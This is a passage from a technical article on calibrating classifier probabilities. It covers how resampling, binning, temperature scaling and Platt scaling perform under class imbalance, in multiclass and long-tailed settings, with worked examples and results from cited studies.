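One of the models was a neural network that predicts self-reported diabetes, which had a base rate of 13.9%. Its Brier score was 0.098 without resampling and rose to 0.160 with SMOTE, 0.173 with oversampling and 0.183 with undersampling. A constant forecast at the base rate would score 0.120, so the probabilities from all three resampled networks were less accurate than that forecast. Random resampling hardly changed the ranking, lowering the AUC from 0.83 to 0.82, while SMOTE lowered it to 0.80.

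The study's calibration intercepts provide a check on the prior correction. If resampling changes only the base rate, a model trained on balanced data should have an intercept of $-\ln\frac{1-\pi'}{\pi'}$. The table compares this prediction with the measured intercepts for four of the models, all of which had intercepts within 0.2 of zero when trained on the original data.

| Task and model | Predicted | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
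|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| 48-hour mortality, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifted all four models by about the predicted amount, so the formula would correct most of the resulting miscalibration. But in a task on weekly low blood sugar, the undersampled XGBoost model had an intercept of −1.02, not the −2.24 implied by the stated base rate.

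For oversampling and SMOTE, the size of the shift depended on the model. The logistic regression's predictions shifted by the full amount each time, but those of the gradient boosting model for mortality barely shifted with SMOTE. This is probably because a very flexible model can already fit nearly all its training cases, so extra copies of the positive ones change little. Subtracting the full 3.03 from the gradient boosting model's logits would make its predicted risks far too low.

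Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and choosing the cut-off to suit the decision. When probabilities are calibrated, the relative harm of false positives and false negatives determines the cut-off, so resampling is unnecessary. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports a similar result for a space launcher, using a neural network to extract the signals for its classifiers. Moving the cut-off gave the best classification and did not affect calibration, while the other methods for handling imbalance made calibration worse.

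### Resampling in tree ensembles

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the effect of resampling on random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The five datasets had between 1.9 and 70 negative cases for each positive one. The table gives the average ECE, computed with ten equal-width evaluation bins, and the average AUC.

| Training and recalibration | ECE | AUC |
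|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Undersampling did by far the most harm. The other methods had small effects, which fits the explanation above. The random forests in this test had no limit on tree depth, so they could fit the training cases very closely.

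SMOTE made calibration worse, but recalibration more than reversed this. However, Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. The two recalibrated models also had a slightly lower AUC than the untreated one, partly because Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration.

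On the most imbalanced dataset, with 34 positive cases among 2,417, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, citing a control in which a random forest trained on a random subsample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But that subsample was also balanced, so the control repeats the undersampling and cannot separate the effect of training set size from the effect of balancing.

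The shift in the base rate alone could explain most of the error. A model that learned nothing from balanced training data would output 0.5 for everyone, and at a base rate of 1.4% its ECE would be 0.486. The prior correction would turn a typical score of 0.41 into about 0.01. Fifty cases drawn at the original base rate would have been a more informative control, though most such samples would contain one positive case or none.

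### Why the formula fails for SMOTE

Liu also applied the prior correction to the gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. Their average ECE did not change significantly (0.090 to 0.096), but on one dataset of census records, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression reduced the average to 0.026.

The formula requires that positive cases look the same in the training data and in use. Undersampling meets this condition because it only removes negative cases at random. SMOTE does not, because it invents new positive ones. As Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe the rule, it takes a positive case $x_i$, picks one of its five nearest positive neighbours $x_j$, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

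$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

The new cases always lie between existing ones, so they are less spread out than real positive cases. If the partners were chosen at random from all positive cases, the variance of the new cases would be two-thirds of the original. Choosing near neighbours makes the reduction smaller, but the new cases still fill gaps where real ones may never occur.

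Liu calls this explanation a hypothesis. The intercepts from Andersen and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that flexible models shift by less than the formula assumes. With logistic regression, SMOTE shifted the coronary artery model by almost exactly the predicted amount, so the formula would probably have worked fairly well there. It is safest to fit a recalibrator on real cases at the real base rate, whichever method produced the training data.

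Platt scaling is commonly used to recalibrate predictions, even after undersampling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that it may be suitable if it could also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend replacing its straight line with a smooth curve fitted to the logits. According to Andersen and colleagues, Carriero, Moons and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that standard recalibration methods could not fully correct the overestimated risks.

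The calibration set should not be resampled. If an analyst rebalances the whole dataset before splitting off the calibration set, the recalibrator will learn the artificial base rate. The calibration set will also contain artificial cases built from training cases, so it will be less independent of the training data than it seems. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 applications of SMOTE, a method that generates such cases, and estimate that resampling comes before splitting in 37% of applications.

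### When the base rate changes after training

The same formula applies when the population changes, even if nobody has resampled the data. Suppose the disease's base rate rises from 1% to 2%. If ill patients still look like earlier ill patients, and healthy patients like earlier healthy ones, the top bin's value of 0.09 should become about 0.17. Bins with a value of exactly 0 or 1 stay the same whatever the new base rate is, which is another reason to avoid those values.

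Sun and colleagues combine binning with the prior correction in two stages. They first fit equal-mass bins on plentiful labels from the old population, the source. They then use a few labels from the new population, the target, to estimate its base rate, and use the formula to adjust the bin values. The second stage estimates a single number, so it needs far less data than fitting new bins would.

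They tested this in a simulation with the same underconfident classifier as in their study of bin counts. The source had 1,000 labels and a base rate of 50%, and the target had 100 labels and a base rate of 10%. The table gives the average over ten runs.

| Method | Miscalibration | Lost sharpness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins from source labels only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.029 |
| Bins from target labels only | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
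| Prior correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Source bins, then prior correction | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.013 |

Using the source bins alone gives the wrong base rate, while using the formula alone leaves the classifier underconfident. Bins fitted to the target labels have the same problem as the hospital's equal-mass bins. A sample of 100 contains about ten positive cases, and the cube-root rule gives about five bins, so most of the positive cases share the top bin with a similar number of negative ones.

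This simulation satisfies the formula's assumption exactly, and its target base rate is not very low. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 100 contains no positive cases about 37% of the time, which makes the estimated base rate zero. At that rate, the theorem behind the method requires about 13,700 target labels for a 10% chance of failure. However, the second stage only needs the base rate, so a reliable figure from another source, such as a disease registry, could replace the labels.

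A bigger problem in practice is that positive cases may look different in the new population. Alsulaimawi gives the example of a model trained in a specialist hospital and then used in primary care, where the same diseases are rarer. The ill patients in primary care may well have milder or earlier disease, which changes the likelihood ratio in a way the formula cannot correct. In *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, Tasche (2025) examines other assumptions for adjusting a classifier to a new base rate, a common task in credit risk, and finds that assumptions about the classifier's AUC are a useful basis for the adjustment.

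### Choosing bins and collecting labels

With equal-mass bins, using fewer bins makes the hospital's problem worse, even though that is the usual advice when data are scarce. With five bins, the top one would hold 2,000 patients and its value would fall from 0.09 to 0.048. With the 22 bins given by the cube-root rule, the top bin's value would rise to only about 0.15. With 100 bins it would be about 0.38, but the other 99 bins would have only about 62 positive cases among them, and many would have none.

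Placing the edges by the number of positive cases works better. In the example, edges at 0.04, 0.1 and 0.3 give four bins:

| Score | Patients | With the disease | Bin value | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 9,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 32% |
| 0.04 to 0.1 | 840 | 45 | 0.054 | 15% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 110 | 19 | 0.17 | 21% |
| Above 0.3 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 | 14% |

For a calibrated network, these bins would raise the expected Brier score by about 0.0003, which is slightly less than ten equal-width bins would and about a fifth as much as ten equal-mass bins would. No bin's value is 0 or 1, and the values rise with the network's score. The doctor with a cut-off of 0.10 would test the same 160 patients as before.

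If a program starts at the highest score and closes each bin at its 25th positive case, the last case in every bin is always positive, which makes the observed frequency slightly too high. Leaving that case out of the average, so that the value is 24 divided by one less than the number of cases in the bin, removes most of this bias. Gupta and Ramdas's guarantee doesn't cover bin edges that depend on the labels, so an analyst who needs the guarantee should choose the edges using other data.

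Smoothing removes zeros, but the target matters even more than usual. With a base rate of 1%, Zadrozny and Elkan's rule requires adding 1,000 imaginary cases to each bin. The top equal-width bin, where all three patients are ill, would fall from 1.00 to 0.013. With equal-mass bins, the top bin would fall from 0.09 to 0.05, and the bins with no ill patients would rise from 0 to 0.005, which is probably much too high for the patients with the lowest scores. The Laplace correction would raise those bins only to 0.001 and leave the top one at 0.09.

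If the raw scores are roughly right, a better target is the average score in the bin. Adding five imaginary cases with the bin's average score of 0.93 to the three real ones gives 0.96. This uses the network's scores to supplement the few real cases, much as scaling-binning uses a fitted curve, and it fails in the same way if the scores are badly wrong.

None of these methods adds information about the positive cases. Isotonic regression has the same limit, and *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning* (2022) notes that it needs many positive samples per class. If the hospital can pay for more labels, it should collect them where positive cases are common. Labelling 2,000 more patients at random would add about 20 positive cases, compared with about 560 if all 2,000 had scores above 0.1. The hospital would have to score about 125,000 patients to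 find 2,000 with scores that high.

Choosing patients by score does not bias a bin's value as long as every patient in the bin is equally likely to be chosen. If the chances differ within a bin, each label needs a weight of $1/q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ was chosen:

$$\hat{p}_b = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_b} y_i / q_i}{\sum_{i \in B_b} 1/q_i}$$

For example, suppose the hospital labels all 160 patients with scores above 0.1 but only a tenth of the 840 with scores between 0.04 and 0.1. If all 1,000 patients share one bin, the unweighted frequency of positives would be about 0.20, and the weighted frequency would be about 0.09, as before. The weights are unnecessary if the bin edges fall where the sampling rate changes, which in this case is at 0.1.

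## Many classes and unequal class sizes

One-vs-rest recalibration makes positive cases rare even when all classes are equally common. With 100 classes, each yes-or-no problem has one positive case for every 99 negative ones. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the ratio is 1 to 999, so a calibration set of 10,000 images contains only about ten of each class.

### How binning can destroy accuracy

Patel and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with 25,000 calibration images and a separate histogram for each class. Before recalibration, the network's top class was right for 80.33% of the test images. Equal-width binning lowered this to 78.52%, and equal-mass binning to 7.78%.

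With 15 equal-mass bins, each bin holds about 1,667 of the 25,000 images, but only 25 images belong to any one class. Even if all 25 are in that class's top bin, the bin's value is only 25/1,667, or 0.015. On average, an image falls in the top bin of 67 different classes, all with nearly the same value, so the network's first choice becomes hard to distinguish from dozens of other classes.

Equal-width bins keep high scores apart, so the top-ranked class usually stays first, but nearly all the lower-ranked classes fall in the lowest bin. The share of images with the right class among the top five fell from 95.10% to 89.06%.

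### Choosing edges with I-Max

Patel and colleagues' own method, I-Max, places the edges so that the bins keep as much information as possible about the label. It maximises the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the bin $M$:

$$I(Y; M) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid M)$$

$H(Y)$ is the log loss from always forecasting the base rate, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is the log loss from forecasting each bin's true rate. The best edges are therefore those that would give the lowest log loss if the analyst knew these true rates.

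The algorithm alternates between the edges and the bin values:

1. Start with a guess for the value of each bin.
2. Between two neighbouring values $p < q$, place the edge at the score $s$ where both values have the same expected log loss.
3. Reset each bin's value to the average raw score in the bin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the edges settle.
5. Replace each bin's value with the observed frequency of positive labels.

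The edge in step 2 has a simple formula:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}{\ln\frac{q}{p}}$$

The edge between bins with values 0.1 and 0.5 is at 0.27, and the edge between bins with values 0.01 and 0.1 is at 0.04. Steps 2 and 3 treat the raw scores as roughly calibrated, and only the last step uses the labels. The edges also depend on the starting guess, because the algorithm finds a local optimum.

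### One recalibrator for all classes

Patel and colleagues merge the yes-or-no problems of similar classes and fit one recalibrator to all of them, because better bin edges don't add positive cases. With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a recalibrator for a single class has only one positive case. The merged set contains a million scores and 1,000 positive cases. The ratio of positive to negative cases is still 1 to 999, but there are now enough positive cases to estimate the bin values.

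The table compares separate and shared recalibrators. "Information kept" is the mutual information as a share of what the raw scores contain.

| Recalibrator | Calibration images | Top class right | Right class in top five | Information kept | Top-label ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.33% | 95.10% | 100% | 0.036 |
| Equal-mass, separate | 25,000 | 7.78% | 27.92% | 38% | 0.061 |
| Equal-mass, shared | 1,000 | 5.02% | 26.75% | 38% | 0.035 |
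| Equal-width, separate | 25,000 | 78.52% | 89.06% | 78% | 0.055 |
| Equal-width, shared | 1,000 | 80.14% | 88.99% | 91% | 0.028 |
| I-Max, separate | 25,000 | 80.27% | 95.01% | 97% | 0.033 |
| I-Max, shared | 1,000 | 80.20% | 94.86% | 97% | 0.020 |

Shared I-Max has the lowest ECE, even though it used one twenty-fifth as many calibration images as the separate version. Sharing did not reduce the accuracy loss from equal-mass binning, so a shortage of data explains little of that loss. Shared equal-mass binning classifies only 5% of the images correctly, but its ECE is almost the same as the original network's because its top probability is only about 0.015.

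Sharing also helps other recalibrators. With 1,000 calibration images, separate isotonic regressions raised the network's top-label ECE to 0.126 and lowered its accuracy to 77.8%. One shared isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.021 and kept the accuracy at 80.2%. For Platt scaling, sharing reduced the top-label ECE from 0.096 to 0.042.

### Why class-wise ECE looks tiny

The original ImageNet network has a top-label ECE of 0.036 but a class-wise ECE of 0.0004. Class-wise ECE is the ECE of each yes-or-no problem, averaged over the classes, and it has a low ceiling when there are many classes. In each bin, the gap between the average score and the observed frequency cannot exceed their sum. Adding up the bins, the ECE for a class is at most its mean score plus its base rate. Both of these average $1/K$ over the $K$ classes, so

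$$\text{class-wise ECE} \le \frac{2}{K}$$

Class-wise ECE can be at most 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with 1,000, so values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable. An ImageNet network that was always certain and always wrong would have a class-wise ECE of about 0.002, so the measured 0.0004 is not especially good.

Patel and colleagues therefore count a prediction for a class only if its probability is above a threshold, usually the class's base rate. This removes the huge number of images that obviously do not belong to the class, and the network's class-wise ECE rises from 0.0004 to 0.049. The threshold also changes how separate equal-width binning compares with the original network. Binning has a slightly lower class-wise ECE without the threshold (0.0003 against 0.0004) but a much higher one with it (0.134 against 0.049).

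The threshold excludes every case with a predicted probability below the base rate, including positive cases that the network missed completely. In a hospital where 1% of patients have a disease, it would exclude an ill patient with a score of 0.005. Thresholding also doesn't measure sharpness. In the ImageNet test, separate equal-mass binning has by far the lowest thresholded error, 0.0016, but its accuracy is only 7.78%.

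The choice of measure also matters on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos whose digits have base rates from 6% to 19%. For this dataset, Patel and colleagues used the same recalibrator only for digits with similar base rates.

| Recalibrator | Accuracy | Top-label ECE | Thresholded class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.08% | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Temperature scaling | 97.08% | 0.011 | 0.033 |
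| I-Max | 96.88% | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| I-Max with temperature-scaled values | 97.06% | 0.009 | 0.016 |

On its own, I-Max beats temperature scaling on the class-wise measure but not on the top-label one. The combination in the last row does best on both. It uses I-Max edges but sets each bin's value from the temperature-scaled scores, much as scaling-binning does. The most common digit is only about three times as common as the rarest, so this test provides little evidence about severe imbalance.

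### Binning by predicted class

Sharing assumes that a score means much the same for every class. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example where it does not. A model predicts disease 1 for half of all patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with a score of 0.6. Its predictions of disease 1 are right 20% of the time, and its predictions of disease 2 are always right. Overall, 60% of the predictions are right, so the usual top-label ECE is zero, even though each patient's probability is off by 0.4.

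Gupta and Ramdas want the scores to be calibrated separately for each predicted class. They reserve the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter condition. Their recalibrator takes the calibration cases for which the network predicted "cat", labels the actual cats 1 and the rest 0, and fits a histogram to all their top scores. It does the same for every other class. To recalibrate a new image's top score, it uses the histogram for the predicted class. This doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

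The method divides the calibration set among the classes and then among the bins. With 5,000 images and 15 bins per class, each bin gets about 33 images on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. Gupta and Ramdas extend their earlier upper bound on the expected ECE to ECE measured separately for each predicted class. If every bin has at least $k$ images, the bound is $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, which is about 0.12 for 33 images and 0.41 for three. Lowering the bound to 0.05 requires 200 images per bin, or a calibration set of 300,000 images for CIFAR-100.

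In their tests, the method lowered this ECE for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.025 to 0.020, and reduced the largest error in any bin from 0.32 to 0.11. On CIFAR-100 it raised the ECE from 0.118 to 0.143. Gupta and Ramdas suggest this happened because some classes had too few predictions. Measurement noise probably contributed too, since dividing 10,000 test images among 1,500 bins leaves about seven in each.

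### Making the probabilities add up to 1

Both Patel et al. and Gupta and Ramdas advise against renormalising after one-vs-rest recalibration. In Gupta and Ramdas's tests with the same ResNet, histogram binning reduced the class-wise ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.0022 to 0.0016 without renormalisation but raised it to 0.0023 with renormalisation.

However, the CIFAR-100 result comes with a loss of sharpness that class-wise ECE does not penalise. Each of the 15 equal-mass bins for a class holds about 333 calibration images, but only about 50 images in the whole calibration set belong to the class. Without renormalisation, therefore, no class can get a probability much above 0.15, however high the network's original probability was.

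Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, argue that users need valid probabilities and that the recalibrator should take renormalisation into account from the start. Their first method uses one non-decreasing function $g$ for all classes. It chooses $g$ to minimise the log loss after renormalisation:

$$-\sum_i \ln \frac{g(s_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g(s_{i,j})}$$

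where $s_{i,j}$ is the score of case $i$ for class $j$ and $y_i$ is its true class. Ordinary isotonic regression has a fast exact solution, but this problem does not. The program starts from the ordinary solution and improves it with small random changes. Because $g$ never decreases, it cannot reverse the order of two classes, although it can make them equal.

The second method sorts an image's scores and recalibrates the running totals. If the scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first three totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which estimate the chance that the right class is among the top one, two or three. If the recalibrated totals are 0.35, 0.58 and 0.85, subtracting consecutive totals gives class probabilities of 0.35, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.15. These add up to 1 automatically, but the third class now ranks above the second.

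Arad and Rosset tested both methods on 75 models and seven datasets. One of the two had the best average rank for top-label ECE on every dataset, and the first method ranked best for log loss on five. For class-wise ECE, they led on only two. Both methods are much slower than temperature scaling. On ImageNet, the first took about 15 minutes and the second about two hours, while temperature scaling took seconds.

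Whether to renormalise depends on the decision. A doctor who only wants to know whether the probability of one disease is above a cut-off can use the recalibrated value for that disease without renormalising it. Someone who compares the expected harm of several treatments needs probabilities that add up to 1.

### Long-tailed training data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few common classes have most of the training images and many rare ones have only a handful. A network trained on such data may be overconfident for some classes and underconfident for others, and a single temperature cannot correct both. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) shows this with PhANNs, a classifier for virus proteins. A shared temperature improved calibration for one category but worsened it for another, which needed a temperature above 1.

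One remedy is to use a separate temperature for each predicted class. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) describes such a method, as do Frenkel and Goldberger (2021). This approach divides all of an image's logits by the same temperature, so the predicted class stays the same. Vector scaling instead gives each class's logit its own multiplier and intercept, as Silva Filho and colleagues explain.

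*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) chooses each class's temperature so that the mean top score equals the accuracy among validation images with that predicted class. This is unreliable for rare classes because, as *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes, a class with few training examples in a long-tailed dataset also has few calibration cases. With ten images and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If all ten predictions are right, the mean score must be 1, so the fit pushes the temperature towards zero.

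Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, fit a single temperature to weighted calibration cases. They assume that the training and calibration sets are long-tailed and that the classes are equally common in use. For each class, they fit a bell curve to the features in the network's last layer. They then move each rare class's curve slightly towards those of similar common classes. The common classes most similar to "woman", for example, are "girl" and "boy". They give more weight to rare-class images that are more likely under the adjusted curve than under the original.

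On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest, this reduced the ECE to 4.0%, compared with 7.7% for ordinary temperature scaling and 17.4% without recalibration. With a ratio of 100, the ECE fell only to 9.8%, compared with 12.2% for temperature scaling. Moving the curves further lowered that 9.8% to 7.0%, but Chen and Su found this on the test set, and a similar shift made the network underconfident when the ratio was 10.

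Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set the temperature according to how an image's top score ranks among the calibration scores. The table compares results from both papers, with ECE in per cent. For Chen and Su, it gives the better of two versions of isotonic regression.

| Test | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Paper's own method |
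|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ratio 10 (Chen and Su) | 20.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ratio 10 (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 19.5 | 19.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ratio 100 (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 48.6 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-LT (Chen and Su) | 10.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-LT (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Temperature scaling reduces the error by very different amounts in the first two rows, even though the networks started out about equally miscalibrated. A temperature that removes only 0.3 points of a 19.5-point error must be close to 1, which would happen if the network already looked well calibrated on the calibration set. The choice of calibration images may therefore explain more of the difference than the choice of network. It is unclear whether the results in the last row reflect long-tailed training, because four of Chakraborty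 and colleagues' five networks have exactly the same ECE before recalibration on ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed version, as on ordinary ImageNet.

Neither comparison includes the correction for class priors. If the classes will be equally common in use, this correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. When the most common class has 100 times as many training examples as the rarest, the correction raises the rarest class's logit by 4.6 relative to that of the most common class.

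A fixed correction for each class also has limits, because it can make one prediction right and another wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, describe three pictures that a network scores as 56%, 70% and 67% "cat", with the rest going to "leopard". The first two show leopards and the third shows a cat. The leopard logit must rise by more than 0.85 to correct the prediction for the second picture, but any increase above 0.71 makes the prediction for the third wrong.

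### Rare species in bird recordings

In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four networks that identify birds in field recordings. Several species can sing at once, so each species has its own yes-or-no score and the scores need not add up to 1. The 19 most common species accounted for half of the samples.

Calibration seemed to be better for rare species, which surprised the researchers. For two of the networks, a species' ECE rose linearly with its number of samples. The ceiling on class-wise ECE explains this pattern, because both networks were underconfident and a network that scores a species near zero has an ECE close to that species' base rate. The reliability diagrams for the other two networks show more overconfidence at low scores for rare species than for common ones.

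Schwinger and colleagues then compared two ways to recalibrate. The first fitted one set of parameters for all species on recordings from a separate dataset. The second fitted parameters for each species on the first ten minutes of each test dataset. They measured the mean score minus the observed frequency, in percentage points. For one network and dataset, the shared temperature worsened this difference from −1.2 to −12.4, while Platt scaling for each species improved it to −0.7. Platt scaling for each species helped in nearly every case.

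The whole gain may come from local data, so this does not establish that species need separate recalibrators. The separate parameters were fit to recordings from the same place as the test recordings, and the shared ones were not. A fairer test would also fit shared parameters to the same ten minutes. The measure also allows positive and negative errors to cancel, and it gives more weight to species with more positive labels. Ten minutes is only 120 five-second clips, and many rare species probably never sing in them.

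### Separate or shared recalibrators

A recalibrator fitted separately to each class is noisy for classes with few calibration cases, while a shared one is biased if the classes need different corrections. The choice between histogram binning and a fitted curve involves a similar tradeoff. If a shared recalibrator outputs 0.8 in a bin where the true rate for one class is 0.7, a separate estimate has lower expected squared error once the class has more than 21 cases in the bin. With 15 equal-mass bins, that is about 315 cases for the class.

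Patel and colleagues tested this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 images to estimate the logit distribution of each class's positive cases, then compared it with merged and separate estimates from smaller samples. The merged estimate was usually closer. For one class, the separate estimate was closer once there were more than 2,000 calibration images. CIFAR-10 favours merging because its ten classes have similar logit distributions, but datasets with more classes have fewer positive cases per class, which also favours merging.

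Arad and Rosset's results fit the same pattern. On ImageNet, shared isotonic regression had a better average rank on every measure than separate regressions. On Yelp reviews, where every class has plenty of examples, the separate regressions ranked better on four of the five measures and tied on log loss.

An analyst can also compromise between the two. One way is to share a recalibrator only among similar classes, as Patel and colleagues did with the SVHN digits. Another is to estimate a correction for each class and move the noisy ones towards a group average. Wang and colleagues do this for the offsets that they add to rare classes' logits:

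$$a^* = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{a} + \lambda\,\mu, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the estimate for the class, $\mu$ is the average for classes of similar frequency, $\sigma^2$ is the variance within the class and $\nu^2$ is the variance between groups. If the estimate is 1.2, the group average is 0.4, and the variances are 0.09 and 0.03, then $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the offset becomes 0.6. Wang and colleagues used the formula to improve rankings and did not test it for calibration. It could also apply to the logarithms of class temperatures.

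## Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling, a common default for neural networks, has no bins. It fits a single number, the temperature $T$, and divides every logit by it before applying the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A two-class network with a logit of 3 outputs a score of 0.953. Dividing the logit by a temperature of $T = 1.5$ gives 2, so the corrected probability is 0.881. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and temperatures below 1 make them more extreme.

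### Fitting the temperature

The program chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. For two classes, the minimum is where

$$\sum_i z_i\,(q_i - y_i) = 0$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of case $i$, $q_i$ its corrected probability and $y_i$ its label.

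Suppose the calibration set has 100 cases with a logit of 3, of which 88 are positive, and 100 with a logit of 1, of which 66 are positive. A temperature of 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.66, which match both groups. If 73 cases in the second group were positive instead, no temperature would match both. The best one would be about 1.38, which gives 0.90 and 0.67, about 0.02 too high for the first group and 0.06 too low for the second. The fit weights each error by the logit, so an error at a logit of 3 counts three times as much as one at a logit of 1.

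Temperature scaling needs little data because it uses every calibration case to estimate one number, the temperature. With 1,000 calibration cases whose logits are all near 3 or −3, a corrected probability of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01. The standard error would be about 0.03 if the probability were estimated from a bin of 100 cases.

Fitting $T$ can fail if the network classifies every calibration case correctly, because the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the corrected probabilities all become 0 or 1. The Python package probmetrics uses Laplace smoothing to prevent this. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, also found a convergence problem, since corrected, in Guo and colleagues' original code. In 1,365 tests on problems with more than two classes, the original code raised the Brier score by 0.0112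 on average, while the probmetrics version lowered it by 0.0024.

Users who have only the scores can use the logarithms of those scores as logits. Temperature scaling then gives the same result as it would with the original logits, apart from rounding, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output.

### What stays the same and what changes

Dividing all of a case's logits by the same temperature leaves the top class unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 at a temperature of 1.5.

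With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change the order of the images by top score. Suppose a network has 100 classes. For one image, the top logit is 1 above a single rival and far above the rest, so the top score is 0.73. For another, the top logit is 6 above each of the other 99, so the top score is 0.80. At a temperature of 1.5, the scores fall to 0.66 and 0.36. A user who accepts only the images with the highest top scores would then choose the first image over the second.

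### Why a temperature cannot correct the base rate

In a two-class problem, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, because its logit is 0 and stays 0 at any temperature. No other score can cross 0.5. If the network's scores are too high on both sides of 0.5, no temperature can lower them all.

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients has only two scores. It outputs 0.9 for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, and 0.1 for everyone else. A hospital then uses it for 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are ill:

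| Score | Ill | Healthy | True rate | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,910 | 0.0011 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |

The score is on the correct side of 0.5 for 9,000 of the 10,000 patients, so the log loss is lowest when the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The best temperature is therefore exactly 1, and temperature scaling leaves the scores unchanged, even though a score of 0.9 is more than ten times too high.

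A variant called ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes, with weights fitted on the calibration set. If the equal probabilities have a large enough weight, no class gets a probability near zero. But with two classes, this variant, like temperature scaling, leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

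### Platt scaling adds an intercept

Platt scaling replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$. In the hospital example, the fit gives $a = 1$ and $b = -4.6$, which corrects both scores. This is the same shift as the prior correction, but it doesn't require knowing the base rate in the training data. Fitting the intercept $b$ by log loss makes the average corrected probability equal the base rate in the calibration set.

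Berta and colleagues examined when the intercept is unnecessary. If the logits in each class are normally distributed with the same variance and means equally far from zero, the correct intercept is the log-odds of the base rate, which is zero only when the two classes are equally common. Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect a zero intercept in practice.

Some software fits the line to the scores instead of the logits, including the scikit-learn version in Berta and colleagues' CalArena benchmark. Even for a calibrated network with evenly spread scores, the best curve of this type changes a score of 0.01 to about 0.07 and 0.99 to about 0.93. When positives are rare, many scores are near 0.01, so the two versions can differ greatly.

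### Three-parameter curves

Beta calibration has separate multipliers for the two ends of the scale:

$$q = \sigma\big(a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c\big)$$

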